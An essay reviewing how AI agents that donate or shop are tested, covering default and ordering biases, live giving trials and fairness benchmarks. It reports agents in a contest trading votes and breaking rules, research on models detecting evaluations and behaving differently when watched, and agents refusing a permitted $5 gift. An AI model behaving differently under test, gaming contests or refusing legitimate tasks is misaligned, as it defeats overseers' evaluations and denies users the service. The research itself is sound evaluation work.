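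In one version of the game, players could accept or decline a default basket at the start. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it was not offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. Most models also chose it close to 51% of the time without the offer. When offered the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 34% to 99%.

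Another version suggested a basket that was no better on average than the others. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time and a late one, made after their provisional choice, 25% of the time. Eight of the 14 models took early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Many took late ones 42 to 77% of the time, but o3 Mini took only 7%. A third version made one row cheaper to reveal. When that row was not the most valuable one, people still opened it first 57% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 95% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro every time.

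Whether this behaviour is bad depends on the standard. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so taking it without looking was a decent strategy. With defaults, people's average score rose from 161 to 175 and nearly all the models ended up between 175 and 179, so a principal who cares only about points would have lost nothing. But GPT-4o, which matched people's score without suggestions, scored lower than people when suggestions appeared.

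The strongest reasoning models behaved much more like people. Cherep and colleagues found no significant difference from the human rates for o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in any of the three versions. But this depended on how much the models reasoned. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time. Low reasoning cost almost 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning about 100 times as much. A donor who saves money by reducing reasoning may therefore get a more suggestible agent than the one the tester examined. Human rates are also a lenient standard, since people moved 37 percentage points towards the default.

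### Agents in simulated shops

The game has no brands, photographs or sales talk. Cherep, Ma and colleagues came closer to ordinary shopping with their product pairs. Their software edits a web page before the agent sees it, for example by adding "This product is a best seller!" below a title. They tested each of 17 models on 1,500 set-ups, which combined ten such messages, 50 pairs and three conditions (no message, a message on one product, or a message on the other). For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each.

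When neither ratings nor prices were matched, 15 of the 17 models preferred the higher-rated product by at least 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people. The effect of product order varied widely. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it saw first by 89 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one it saw second by 35, and people favoured the first by 4. The human figures are imprecise, and only the effect of the added messages, about 10 points, was statistically significant. Still, an order effect of 89 points is far too large to be explained by the small comparison group.

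Halimeh and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their agents used a web browser to buy ingredients for a meal with friends from an online grocery shop. Each of the 3,600 agents chose between two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices in total. Some agents saw a neutral shop, some saw one product preselected in every category, and some saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction.

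| Target product | Chosen without reasoning | Chosen with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Marked for customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Averaged over both reasoning settings, preselecting a product multiplied the odds that an agent chose it by 8.7, and a satisfaction mark multiplied them by 37. More reasoning weakened the effect of preselection but strengthened that of the satisfaction mark, so a tester can't assume that an agent which reasons longer is less biased overall. The effects also varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%. The weakening seemed to occur mainly in larger models and the strengthening mainly in smaller ones, but Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and treat it as tentative.

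The effect of the satisfaction mark is weak evidence of bias, however large it is. The agents had no instructions about what their user liked, and a sensible shopper choosing between two similar cartons of milk would also take the one that satisfied more customers. The researchers assigned the mark at random, but the agents could not have known that. Preselection is a better test because it reveals less about quality.

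These shops present all the options from the start, whereas in a market where agents negotiate, offers arrive one after another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes such a market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. To test for order effects, the researchers used three identical businesses and varied only their order.

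Position in the search results had little effect on the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the order in which offers arrived had a very large effect. Agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%).

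Taking the first offer saves the customer time and does no harm when all the offers are identical, but it does harm when later offers are better. The researchers suspect that this helps explain another result. When they raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. With more poor matches to contact, an agent is more likely to hear from one of them first. If charities' own agents start answering donors' questions, a tester will have to shuffle the order of the replies as well as the order of the list.

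### What invented options leave out

Critics object that invented appeals are unlike the ones people donate to. A real appeal has a website, a history, press coverage and perhaps a local partner who can be contacted. Its features also tend to occur together, so an appeal with audited accounts usually has more staff and donors too. An agent that relies on accounts when it has no other information might almost ignore them when it can check everything else. It may also recognise that two nearly identical appeals are a test and behave differently.

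Cherep, Ma and colleagues concede that forced choices between two products limit how well their estimates carry over to richer settings. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* makes a similar concession about the size of its effects.

They reply that an experiment does not have to invent everything. Allouah and colleagues started from real Amazon listings and changed only selected details. A tester could likewise take ten real appeals and edit the copies that the agent sees, adding a deadline to one or removing the donor count from another. This works less well if the agent can search the web, because it may find the original page and detect the mismatch. Experimenters can also check whether an effect persists when the setting changes. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list, the agents still favoured certain positions, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's favoured position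 changed to third.

This is a good answer to the claim that the biases exist only in the laboratory, but it doesn't show how large they are elsewhere. The experiments on product pairs suggest that matching the products closely inflates the biases. The table shows the effect of the added sales messages, in percentage points, as the products became more alike.

| | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
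|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | −8 | −6 |

When two products have the same rating and price, an agent has little else to choose by, so a sales message can determine which one it picks. GPT-5's 53 points show that it responds to such messages. The 13 points are a better guide to how often they would change a purchase, because real products usually differ in other ways.

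A tester who has found a bias with matched appeals should therefore reintroduce realistic differences. For example, both appeals could start by offering a food parcel for 10 dollars, and the tester could then raise the price in the documented appeal until the agent switches to the undocumented one. If the agent switches at 10.50 dollars, documents are little more than a tie-breaker. If it still picks the documented appeal at 20 dollars, its preference for documents halves the amount of food the donor's money buys.

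## The case for watching agents spend real money

In a staged test, the tester decides which differences the agent sees, even when the test involves raising the price of a food parcel until the agent switches appeals. Supporters of live deployment, in which an agent allocates real resources among real options, want to know what the agent does when nobody has prepared the choice. Novikau, who founded zooidfund and has worked in humanitarian aid for more than 20 years, argues that giving is a series of steps, from drawing up a shortlist to writing to the recipient, each with its own moral stakes. Novikau thinks donors should start delegating some of these steps now, within clear limits, because doing so will produce evidence about where delegation works and fails.

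### What real money changes

Some people will lie to get real money from agents. A tester can write false appeals for an experiment, but they will contain only the tricks the tester has thought of. Agents can also do things that a designer didn't foresee. Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, held a contest in which AI agents submitted projects and voted on a $30,000 prize pool. Circle reported that some agents ignored the rules, traded votes or tried to send tokens to the agent running the contest. A simulation that only let agents judge projects on merit could not have revealed the vote trading.

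Real money also gives people a reason to investigate mistakes: a donor who has lost 50 dollars to an invented emergency has a strong reason to find out why the agent treated it as real. The agent doesn't bear that loss, though, and it will treat a real wallet and a simulated one alike if it can't tell them apart. Real money can therefore change the agent's choice only through something it can detect, such as a genuine card number or a live website.

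Such details can matter a great deal, according to *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers in computer science, so its tone is humorous, but the payments were real. They gave 11 agents the details of a prepaid card holding 5 dollars. The prompt called it a thank-you gift and asked each agent to spend it on whatever it wanted, without mentioning charity. Seven agents refused, one deliberated and then stalled, and three donated the money.

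One refusal came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.1. It told the researchers to freeze the card at once, then offered to help them spend "a fictional 5 safely". A tester who had only asked this agent where it would donate 5 dollars might well have gotten a sensible answer, and would not have learned that it would refuse to pay.

This only partly supports the argument from real stakes, because most of the refusals were about the card, not where the money should go. MiniMax 2.5 reasoned that it was dealing with a scam. Claude's browser extension cited a rule against typing card details into forms and offered to do the other steps. These agents might have behaved very differently with a wallet their owner had set up for them. Agents can also recognise an experiment when the money is real. Claude Code, which was running in the folder that held the draft paper, named the conference,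 guessed that the researchers were studying scams or planted instructions, and said it was happy to be counted as a refusal.

Live websites also create obstacles. In one run, a cookie notice covered the card fields, and its dismiss button was partly off the screen. The agent had to zoom out, close the notice, zoom back in and find the form again. If an agent gave up at that point and funded a charity with a simpler page, it would be favouring that charity for its web design. A test that ends when the agent names its choice would miss this bias.

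### A platform where nobody checks the appeals

The donor with 1,000 dollars and ten appeals would find a similar task on zooidfund, where individuals, community groups and charities can all post appeals. The platform moderates appeals for harmful content but does not check whether they are true. ClawHub's *zooidfund*, the install page for an add-on that connects agents to the platform, warns that an appeal's author may be exaggerating, leaving things out or making everything up. Agents search the appeals through software tools. There is no public gallery, because the founder did not want to put suffering on display.

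Every agent on the platform belongs to a donor, and its decisions depend on its model and on the persona and instructions the donor has written. A donor can let the agent browse only, have it propose a gift and wait for approval, or allow it to pay on a schedule. ClawHub's sample instruction for scheduled giving tells the agent to review appeals every Tuesday, give 50 dollars if one fits its mission and the evidence supports it, and treat doing nothing as a valid choice.

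To make a gift on zooidfund, the agent specifies an appeal, an amount and a reason, and gets back the wallet address of the appeal's author. A separate payment tool sends the money in USDC, whose coins are worth a dollar each. The agent then reports the transaction number, and the platform checks the sender, recipient and amount against the public payment record before adding the gift to its feed. The platform never holds the money, so it can't refund a mistake. If the agent doesn't report the transaction, the recipient keeps the money but the gift never appears on the feed, so a tester should compare the feed with the agent's wallet history.

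ClawHub's *zooidfund* (2026), an automated security review, warned in May that a convincing false appeal could sway an agent. It advised donors to approve each gift at first and to use a separate wallet with a low balance. The review covered the add-on's files and did not run any agents, so it doesn't show how often agents fall for false appeals. The platform's records can't show this either. They show that an agent paid, but somebody would have to investigate the recipient to learn whether the story was true.

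Authors can support their appeals with medical records, hospital letters, property papers and photographs. An agent can open these files only if it has donated at least 10 dollars through the platform in the past 30 days. Each request then costs one cent, even for files the agent has already opened. The barrier is meant to stop people from collecting private documents in bulk. The founder has also given the minimum as 1 dollar and expects to adjust it, so a tester needs to note which figure applied during the test.

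A new agent therefore makes its first gifts without reading any of the evidence, but it can see the number and types of files in each appeal because that summary is free. If it prefers documented appeals at this stage, it must be responding to the existence of the documents rather than their contents. Comparing gifts before and after the agent reaches the minimum doesn't isolate the value of the contents, because by then the agent has also seen more appeals and its owner may have rewritten its instructions.

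The add-on may also influence the result. ClawHub states that it leaves judgement to the persona, yet its instructions describe evidence as the strongest sign of credibility on the platform. They also rate an appeal with one photograph and one medical record above one with ten photographs and no documents. If agents on zooidfund favour documented appeals, this wording could be part of the cause. A tester would have to run the same agents without it to find out.

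Each gift appears on the feed with the agent's name, the amount and the agent's reason for giving. Other agents can look up earlier gifts to an appeal, and the reasons for them, before deciding. The feed gives researchers more information than a bank statement would, but it also lets one agent's decision affect the next, so the gifts are not independent trials. Agents also write their reasons for an audience, and may not mention the order in which the appeals were listed or the "by Friday" sentence, even if one of them determined the choice.

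### One operator and two agents

The founder runs both known donor agents, CauseClaw and Hermesmoltycu5to. Each has its own wallet, personality and charitable aims, and decides for itself how to donate. The founder reports that the appeals vary in quality but are real in the sense that other people created them. Both agents have already shown failure modes, according to the founder, who considers the experiment too small to support conclusions. The agents use Moltbook and The Colony, two forums where AI agents post, to discuss their behaviour.

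Between donations, the founder keeps improving how the agents judge credibility and resist manipulation. A few months of gifts therefore come from several versions of each agent, so a change in what the agents fund could reflect new appeals, a new model or new instructions.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, the founder presented zooidfund as a source of missing data for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Cole replied that this was badly oversold because the logs are "application telemetry", small traces of one product in use, from agents whose models somebody else trained. They don't show what an agent does when its constraints fail, or whether it would deceive its operator. The founder called the criticism fair and agreed that the current activity can't be described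 as an alignment data set, but maintained that charitable uses of agents are underdeveloped and will produce useful data about behaviour if commercial ones do.

Cole's objection is convincing against the larger claim but weaker against a narrower one. Someone who wants to know whether an agent favours certain kinds of appeal needs records of agents choosing between appeals, however niche they are. The more serious problem is that one person built the platform, runs both agents and reports on them. The founder has asked other donors to run agents with their own budgets and keep fuller records, which would help.

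### Choosing from every charity in the world

Agents in the AI Village had to find a charity themselves, whereas on zooidfund other people supply the options. The project gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat room, then streams what they do. The nonprofit Sage Future launched it with backing from Open Philanthropy, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. The agents' goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could for it. Because they were raising money rather than donating it, the choice of charity was the only allocation they made.

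Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the 2025 campaign, which ran for 30 days at about two hours a day, raised 1,481 dollars for Helen Keller International, which runs vitamin A programmes, and 503 dollars for Malaria Consortium. According to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, the agents chose Helen Keller International after briefly discussing figures from GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited a cost of 3,500 dollars per life saved. The agents later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the European Union who could not give to US-based charities.

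At least one agent had preferred a different charity before the group agreed. GPT-4o's first choice was the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, another AI-written summary. To learn each model's leanings, a tester would have to ask the agents separately, before they talk to each other.

In 2026 a new group of agents received the same goal and unanimously chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). One agent, gemini-3-1-pro, writes in *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website* that the agents never handled the money, which went from donors to the charity through a giving site. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended the choice by calling emergency care in conflict zones one of the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis" (EA stands for effective altruism). It did not name any analysis, whereas the 2025 group had at least mentioned a source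 and a number.

The second campaign raised 510 dollars from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first one's total, although its agents were far more capable. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to the audience. Viewers were the main donors in 2025, when they could also talk to the agents and help them. In 2026 the chat was closed to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for agents. For weeks the agents believed they had beaten the previous year's total, because they had found a page showing only 232 dollars. A human organiser eventually corrected them (AI Digest, *#rest Collaboration Showcase*).

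Tekofsky defends the project as a field experiment, closer to an anthropologist's stay in a village than to laboratory work. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened and the public has changed since. That is a good reason to watch for surprises, such as agents advertising to each other, and not to compare the two totals as if they measured the agents.

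The three agents that spent the free 5 dollars had an equally open choice. Codex with GPT-5.3 considered the games site itch.io, the Internet Archive and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It proposed Wikimedia and asked the researchers to complete the payment. The 5 dollar donation took 15 minutes of a researcher's time, worth about 10 dollars.

The other two gifts came from ChatGPT's browser agent. With its memory of the user's past conversations on, it chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and explained that this suited the user's work as a cybersecurity researcher. With memory off, it chose Doctors Without Borders. Cesarano and colleagues conclude that memory influenced the choice. The agent's explanation makes this plausible, but they ran each condition only once, and the agent might also have chosen different charities in two runs with identical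 settings.

The paper also treats the three gifts as an encouraging sign about the values of AI models, but all three donors used OpenAI models, and people approved or completed at least two of the payments. The agents also had no principal whose aims they could serve or neglect, since the researchers had told them to please themselves. Giving to a cause the user likes, for example, would count as sycophantic under those instructions but could be exactly what a person donating through an agent wants.

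### Grants that depend on results

A grant programme can attach conditions to its payments and see what recipients do with the money. Tenfold tried this with Polybrain, an AI that allocated grants for projects on Polygon, a blockchain network. Five teams could each receive 40,000 POL, the network's token, in stages as they met agreed milestones. The projects included a WhatsApp assistant for newcomers to the network and a service that dubs educational videos. Tenfold published the full applications and the AI's evaluations.

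The *Tenfold Polybrain S2 Grant Program Thread* reports a lot of success in detecting fraud and in finding good applications that people had overlooked. The organisers were judging their own programme, so they had an interest in a good result. Five of the ten selected teams dropped out, for reasons that included failed identity checks, changes of plan and fraud, so at least one dishonest team had got through the selection.

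To check the claim about overlooked applications, someone would need to know how human reviewers rank the same applications and how the rejected projects turned out. An outsider could use the published files to learn the first, by having reviewers score the applications without seeing the AI's evaluations and then comparing the two rankings.

It is also hard to judge the choices by their later results. Reframe Megamind, a project that turns scientific papers into personal health experiments, received 20,000 of its 40,000 POL and then stopped because the token's price had collapsed. An excellent allocator could have picked the same project and seen the same outcome.

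### What the trials recorded

The trials differ in who supplied the options and in how much of each decision an outsider can reconstruct.

| Trial | Agents | Decisions | Money | Who chose the options | What was logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zooidfund | Two known, both run by the founder | Which appeals to fund, how much to give, or whether to give at all | USDC from each agent's wallet | Anyone who posts an appeal | Amount, stated reason and transaction for each reported gift |
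| AI Village, 2025 | Four at a time, seven models in all | One group choice of charity and one later addition | 1,984 dollars raised | The agents, from any charity | Screens and group chat |
| AI Village, 2026 | Five, and a sixth in the last days | One group choice of charity | 510 dollars raised | The agents, from any charity | Live stream, agents' posts and websites |
| Free beer | 11 by the paper's count, which includes ChatGPT's browser agent three times | 11 responses, including three gifts | 5 dollars offered each time, 15 spent | The agents, from anything on the internet | Outcome, recipient and agents' replies |
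| Polybrain | One AI allocator | Ten teams selected, five left after dropouts | Up to 200,000 POL | Teams that applied | Applications, AI evaluations and milestone updates |

Trials that give agents the most choice are the hardest to check for bias. When an agent can pick any charity, nobody can tell which ones it considered and rejected without a record of what it searched for and opened. Polybrain's public applications come closest to a complete list of options.

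Giving through ordinary chatbots could soon produce far more live choices than any of these projects. *Nonprofits can now raise more with Agentic Giving from Fundraise Up* (Funk, 2026) announces a service that lets donors give without leaving an AI assistant. In the company's example, the assistant names a few nonprofits that help after wildfires and the donor picks one. A record of gifts alone would not include the charities the assistant left out.

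The founder of zooidfund asks donors to keep this kind of information, including what their agents considered, rejected or referred back to a person. A tester would also want a copy of every appeal as the agent saw it, the order of the list, the donor counts at the time, the files the agent opened, and the exact model and instructions. With these records, the tester could reconstruct a real decision, including its messy appeals, and rerun it with one feature changed.

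## Whether the form of the test decides the result

A tester who reruns a recorded decision still has to choose a format for the question, such as asking the agent to score each appeal on its own, rank all ten, or divide the 1,000 dollars among them. A stable bias should appear in every format. If it appears in one but vanishes or reverses in another, the result may reflect the format as much as the agent.

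Some researchers who audit language models for race and gender bias have found that the models favour women and ethnic minorities. Others have found the opposite, occasionally for the same model. In July 2026 Martin Lukk of the University of Toronto published *FairFund-Bench*, which gives the same models the same appeals in several formats to test whether format explains the disagreement.

### One set of appeals, three tasks

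Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical needs, rent or education, using 1.29 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. The appeals describe 15 situations, each in five versions that give different causes for the need: no stated cause, outside events such as a layoff, the person's own choice, a stigmatised cause such as drinking, and the same stigmatised cause with the person now in treatment. Each appeal appears under names that suggest a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which makes 600 appeals (75 × 4 × 2). Nothing else signals race or gender. Lukk picked names that people had rated as about equally competent and hardworking.

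Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two, four or five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the same groups. Some groups were transparent tests, in which the appeals differed only in the feature under study, and others were disguised tests, in which each appeal also described a different situation.

The table shows how the models treated minority claimants compared with White ones. A plus sign means better treatment.

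| Task | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone (points) | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Ranking side by side (positions) | no clear effect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The reversal is clearest for Asian claimants, the only group whose 95% intervals exclude zero in both tasks. Gender made no clear difference to the ratings.

When the models divided money, it mattered far more whether the test was transparent.

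| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Race tests the median model split equally | 100% | 2% |
| Gender tests the median model split equally | 100% | 28% |
| Mean race gap | 36 dollars | 121 dollars |
| Mean gender gap | 25 dollars | 102 dollars |

The race gap is the absolute difference between what White claimants and each other group received, averaged over groups and models. Even the larger race gap is 1.2% of the budget, or $12 of the donor's $1,000. Grok 4.20 was the main exception to equal splitting, dividing the money equally in only about a third of the transparent race tests.

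The stated cause of need affected allocations much more. People whose need came from outside events received 469 dollars more on average than people whose own choices had caused it, who in turn received 691 dollars more than people with a stigmatised cause. Starting treatment added another 795 dollars, although Grok 4.20's bonus of 3,508 dollars inflates that average. For nearly every model, these effects had the same direction in all three tasks, so the format does not fully determine the result. Testers can trust the direction of a large effect more than that of a small one.

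However, the size of even these effects depended on the wording. In disguised tests, the median model gave people whose need had an outside cause $165 more than people who had caused their own need. The gap rose to $280 when the instructions mentioned who would benefit most, and to $381 when they mentioned who was most deserving. If a donor writes "the most deserving" instead of "the highest priority", the allocation may therefore be harsher on people who caused their own need.

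### How a disguised test can still give an answer

If appeals differ in several ways at once, a tester can't tell from one prompt which difference affected the payments. Varying the features in a balanced pattern across several prompts solves this. Like a factorial design, this method changes more than one feature at a time, but it never shows the agent two versions of the same appeal side by side.

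In this invented example, an agent divides $1,000 between an appeal for food and an appeal for a well. One appeal has an extra report.

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Paid to first | Paid to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food, with report | Well, no report | 650 | 350 |
| 2 | Well, with report | Food, no report | 450 | 550 |
| 3 | Food, no report | Well, with report | 610 | 390 |
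| 4 | Well, no report | Food, with report | 410 | 590 |

From the first prompt alone, the report seems to be worth 300 dollars. Across all four prompts, appeals with the report average 520 dollars and appeals without it average 480, so its effect is 40 dollars. The agent's preferences for food (200 dollars) and for first place (60 dollars) cancel out because the food appeal and the appeal in first place each include the report in two prompts and omit it in the other two.

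*FairFund-Bench* uses this four-prompt pattern for gender. For race, it uses a Graeco-Latin square, in which each prompt contains four appeals and, over four prompts, each racial group appears once in every position and once with every situation. The cancelling is exact only if the effects are additive. If a report helped the well appeal but not the food appeal, the tester would see only the average effect and would need more prompts to find the difference.

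### Chance, newer models and other decisions

The rise from 36 to 121 dollars probably overstates how much bias the disguised test uncovers. The gap ignores direction, so chance differences raise its average instead of cancelling out. If a model has no bias but chance gives its measured gap a standard deviation of 100 dollars around zero, the absolute gap will still average about 80 dollars. Equal splits have no chance variation, so a disguised test would show a larger gap even if names had no effect.

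Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same decision, and read the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But six random draws span 2.53 standard deviations on average and two span 1.13, so an unbiased model would produce a ratio of about 2.25. A tester who compared the spread of ten versions of an appeal with the spread of two repeat runs should expect a ratio of 2.7 from chance alone.

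A placebo test measures how large a gap chance alone produces. The tester sorts appeals into groups that have no relevant differences and runs the same analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran added placebo tests in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), when they checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and allowed ties in the rankings.

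They found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Black applicants still had a rating advantage of 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant after that correction. Extra rankings of job applicants ruled out a penalty as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian claimants. The rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

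A test may find no disparity because it is insensitive, so Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities as small as the ones in dispute. They then reran Lukk's appeals on the five models and got effects in the original directions, with intervals that included zero. The reversal might therefore depend on the aid appeals themselves. It might also depend on forced ranking, since Lukk's prompt did not allow ties. When Lukk added the invalid tied answers back in, the estimates barely changed, but the models had still been asked for a strict order.

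List order mattered at least as much as the names. Being first was worth 0.11 positions, more than the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference was within the margin of error.

These results come from bare prompts, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may no longer hold, but an agent that shows no bias on a bare prompt may still show it when working from a donor's long brief.

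### Why models split the money equally

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits in transparent tests. The models may recognise a bias test and give the answer that looks good. They may have learned to split equally from similar tests in their training data, without inferring the purpose of the prompt. Or equal treatment may be right, because a name is no reason to give one person more than another.

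Lukk doubts that fairness is the whole explanation, because a fair model should ignore names whether or not the comparison is obvious. But a disguised test requires a harder judgement. A model could pay identical appeals equally on principle and still slightly favour certain names when it has to weigh a lost job against a wrecked car.

Transparent tests of the cause of need produced almost no equal splits (a median of 3%). Lukk takes this as a sign that training has targeted race and gender in particular, but the cause of need gives a model a basis for choosing between people, which a name does not. Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison, using applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these sets, as they did all the sets that differed only in racially distinctive names. This supports the fairness explanation, because the models treated otherwise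 identical applications equally even when no protected group was involved. Recognition of the test could still explain the ties, because the models called the hobby sets fairness or bias tests 89% of the time when asked what the requests were for.

Some evidence also suggests that models learn to respond to the look of a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronoun fits a person with a given physical trait, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction, as test questions usually do. Test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. A trained habit could explain this, but so could the wording, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different question from asking for the first word that comes to mind.

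To separate the explanations, a researcher needs a model whose training is public. Lukk suggests OLMo, an open model family with published training data and intermediate versions. A researcher could run the transparent tests on versions trained with and without examples of bias tests. If equal splitting depended on those examples, it would be a learned response. The researcher could also alter the model's internal signal for "this is a test" without changing the prompt. If the model then stopped splitting equally, its recognition of the test would be the more likely cause. If it still split equally after both changes, that would support the fairness explanation.

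*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models examined. In two Olmo models, the signal appeared before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it became clearer during the first stage of that training. The study did not have the models divide money, so nobody yet knows whether the signal affects how often models split money equally.

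### What happens when a model recognises a test

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would give 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to the rate in ordinary use, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

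Whether models appear to recognize a disguised fairness test also depends on how researchers ask about its purpose. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, models identified 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests. This doesn't show that the disguise failed, because the models also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no contrast between groups. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised tests.

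A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had detected the test. The internal signal for a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and may comply with harmful requests more readily if they see no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including experiments in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language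 Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition may be separate abilities.

A model can stop mentioning that it is being tested and still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to computer code more often during tests. After they suppressed every mention of testing in one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between test and ordinary settings remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Because they had trained the models to behave differently in tests, the experiment shows that such a gap can stay hidden but doesn't show that it is common.

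*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in its scenarios, whether models recognized a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting was. If this also holds for donation tests, a believable request, such as spending a monthly giving budget, would do more to disguise the test than adding photographs to the appeals.

### Asking for an opinion and watching a choice

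A tester could simply ask the agent whether it prefers appeals with audited accounts. Economists call the answer a stated preference, and they call the preference implied by a person's choices a revealed preference. The two often differ in people, and Bo, Mok and Anderson found that they differed in language models too (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026).

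In mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model gave the experts a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. In a separate experiment on six tasks, the models saw ten predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm and the true outcomes, then bet 100 dollars on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half the trials, so an unbiased model that read the records correctly would have bet on each equally often.

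Instead, the models preferred the algorithm, choosing it 70% of the time when the task was predicting student performance. Bo and colleagues' regression implies that the smaller models picked the better predictor in about 78% of trials when the algorithm was better, but only 31% when the human was. The preference disappeared when both predictors were algorithms, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused it.

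The two experiments differ in more than format, because the trust ratings involved no performance records. It is consistent to trust doctors in general and still bet against one with a poor record, but it isn't sensible to bet against an expert who has just been right 90% of the time. A tester who had relied on the trust ratings would have looked for a bias in the wrong direction.

Much of this changed when Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average trust gap was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert. The smaller models now picked the better predictor in roughly 93% of trials when it was human and 98% when it was an algorithm, and the remaining preference for algorithms narrowly missed statistical significance. The models now favoured algorithms more in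 their stated answers than in their bets, which reversed the earlier mismatch.

### Testing in several formats and reporting disagreement

The main test should use the format in which the agent will work. For the donor, that means dividing 1,000 dollars among ten different appeals, with permission to hold money back, using the payment tool it will use in that work. Before the first run, the tester states that this test will provide the main result.

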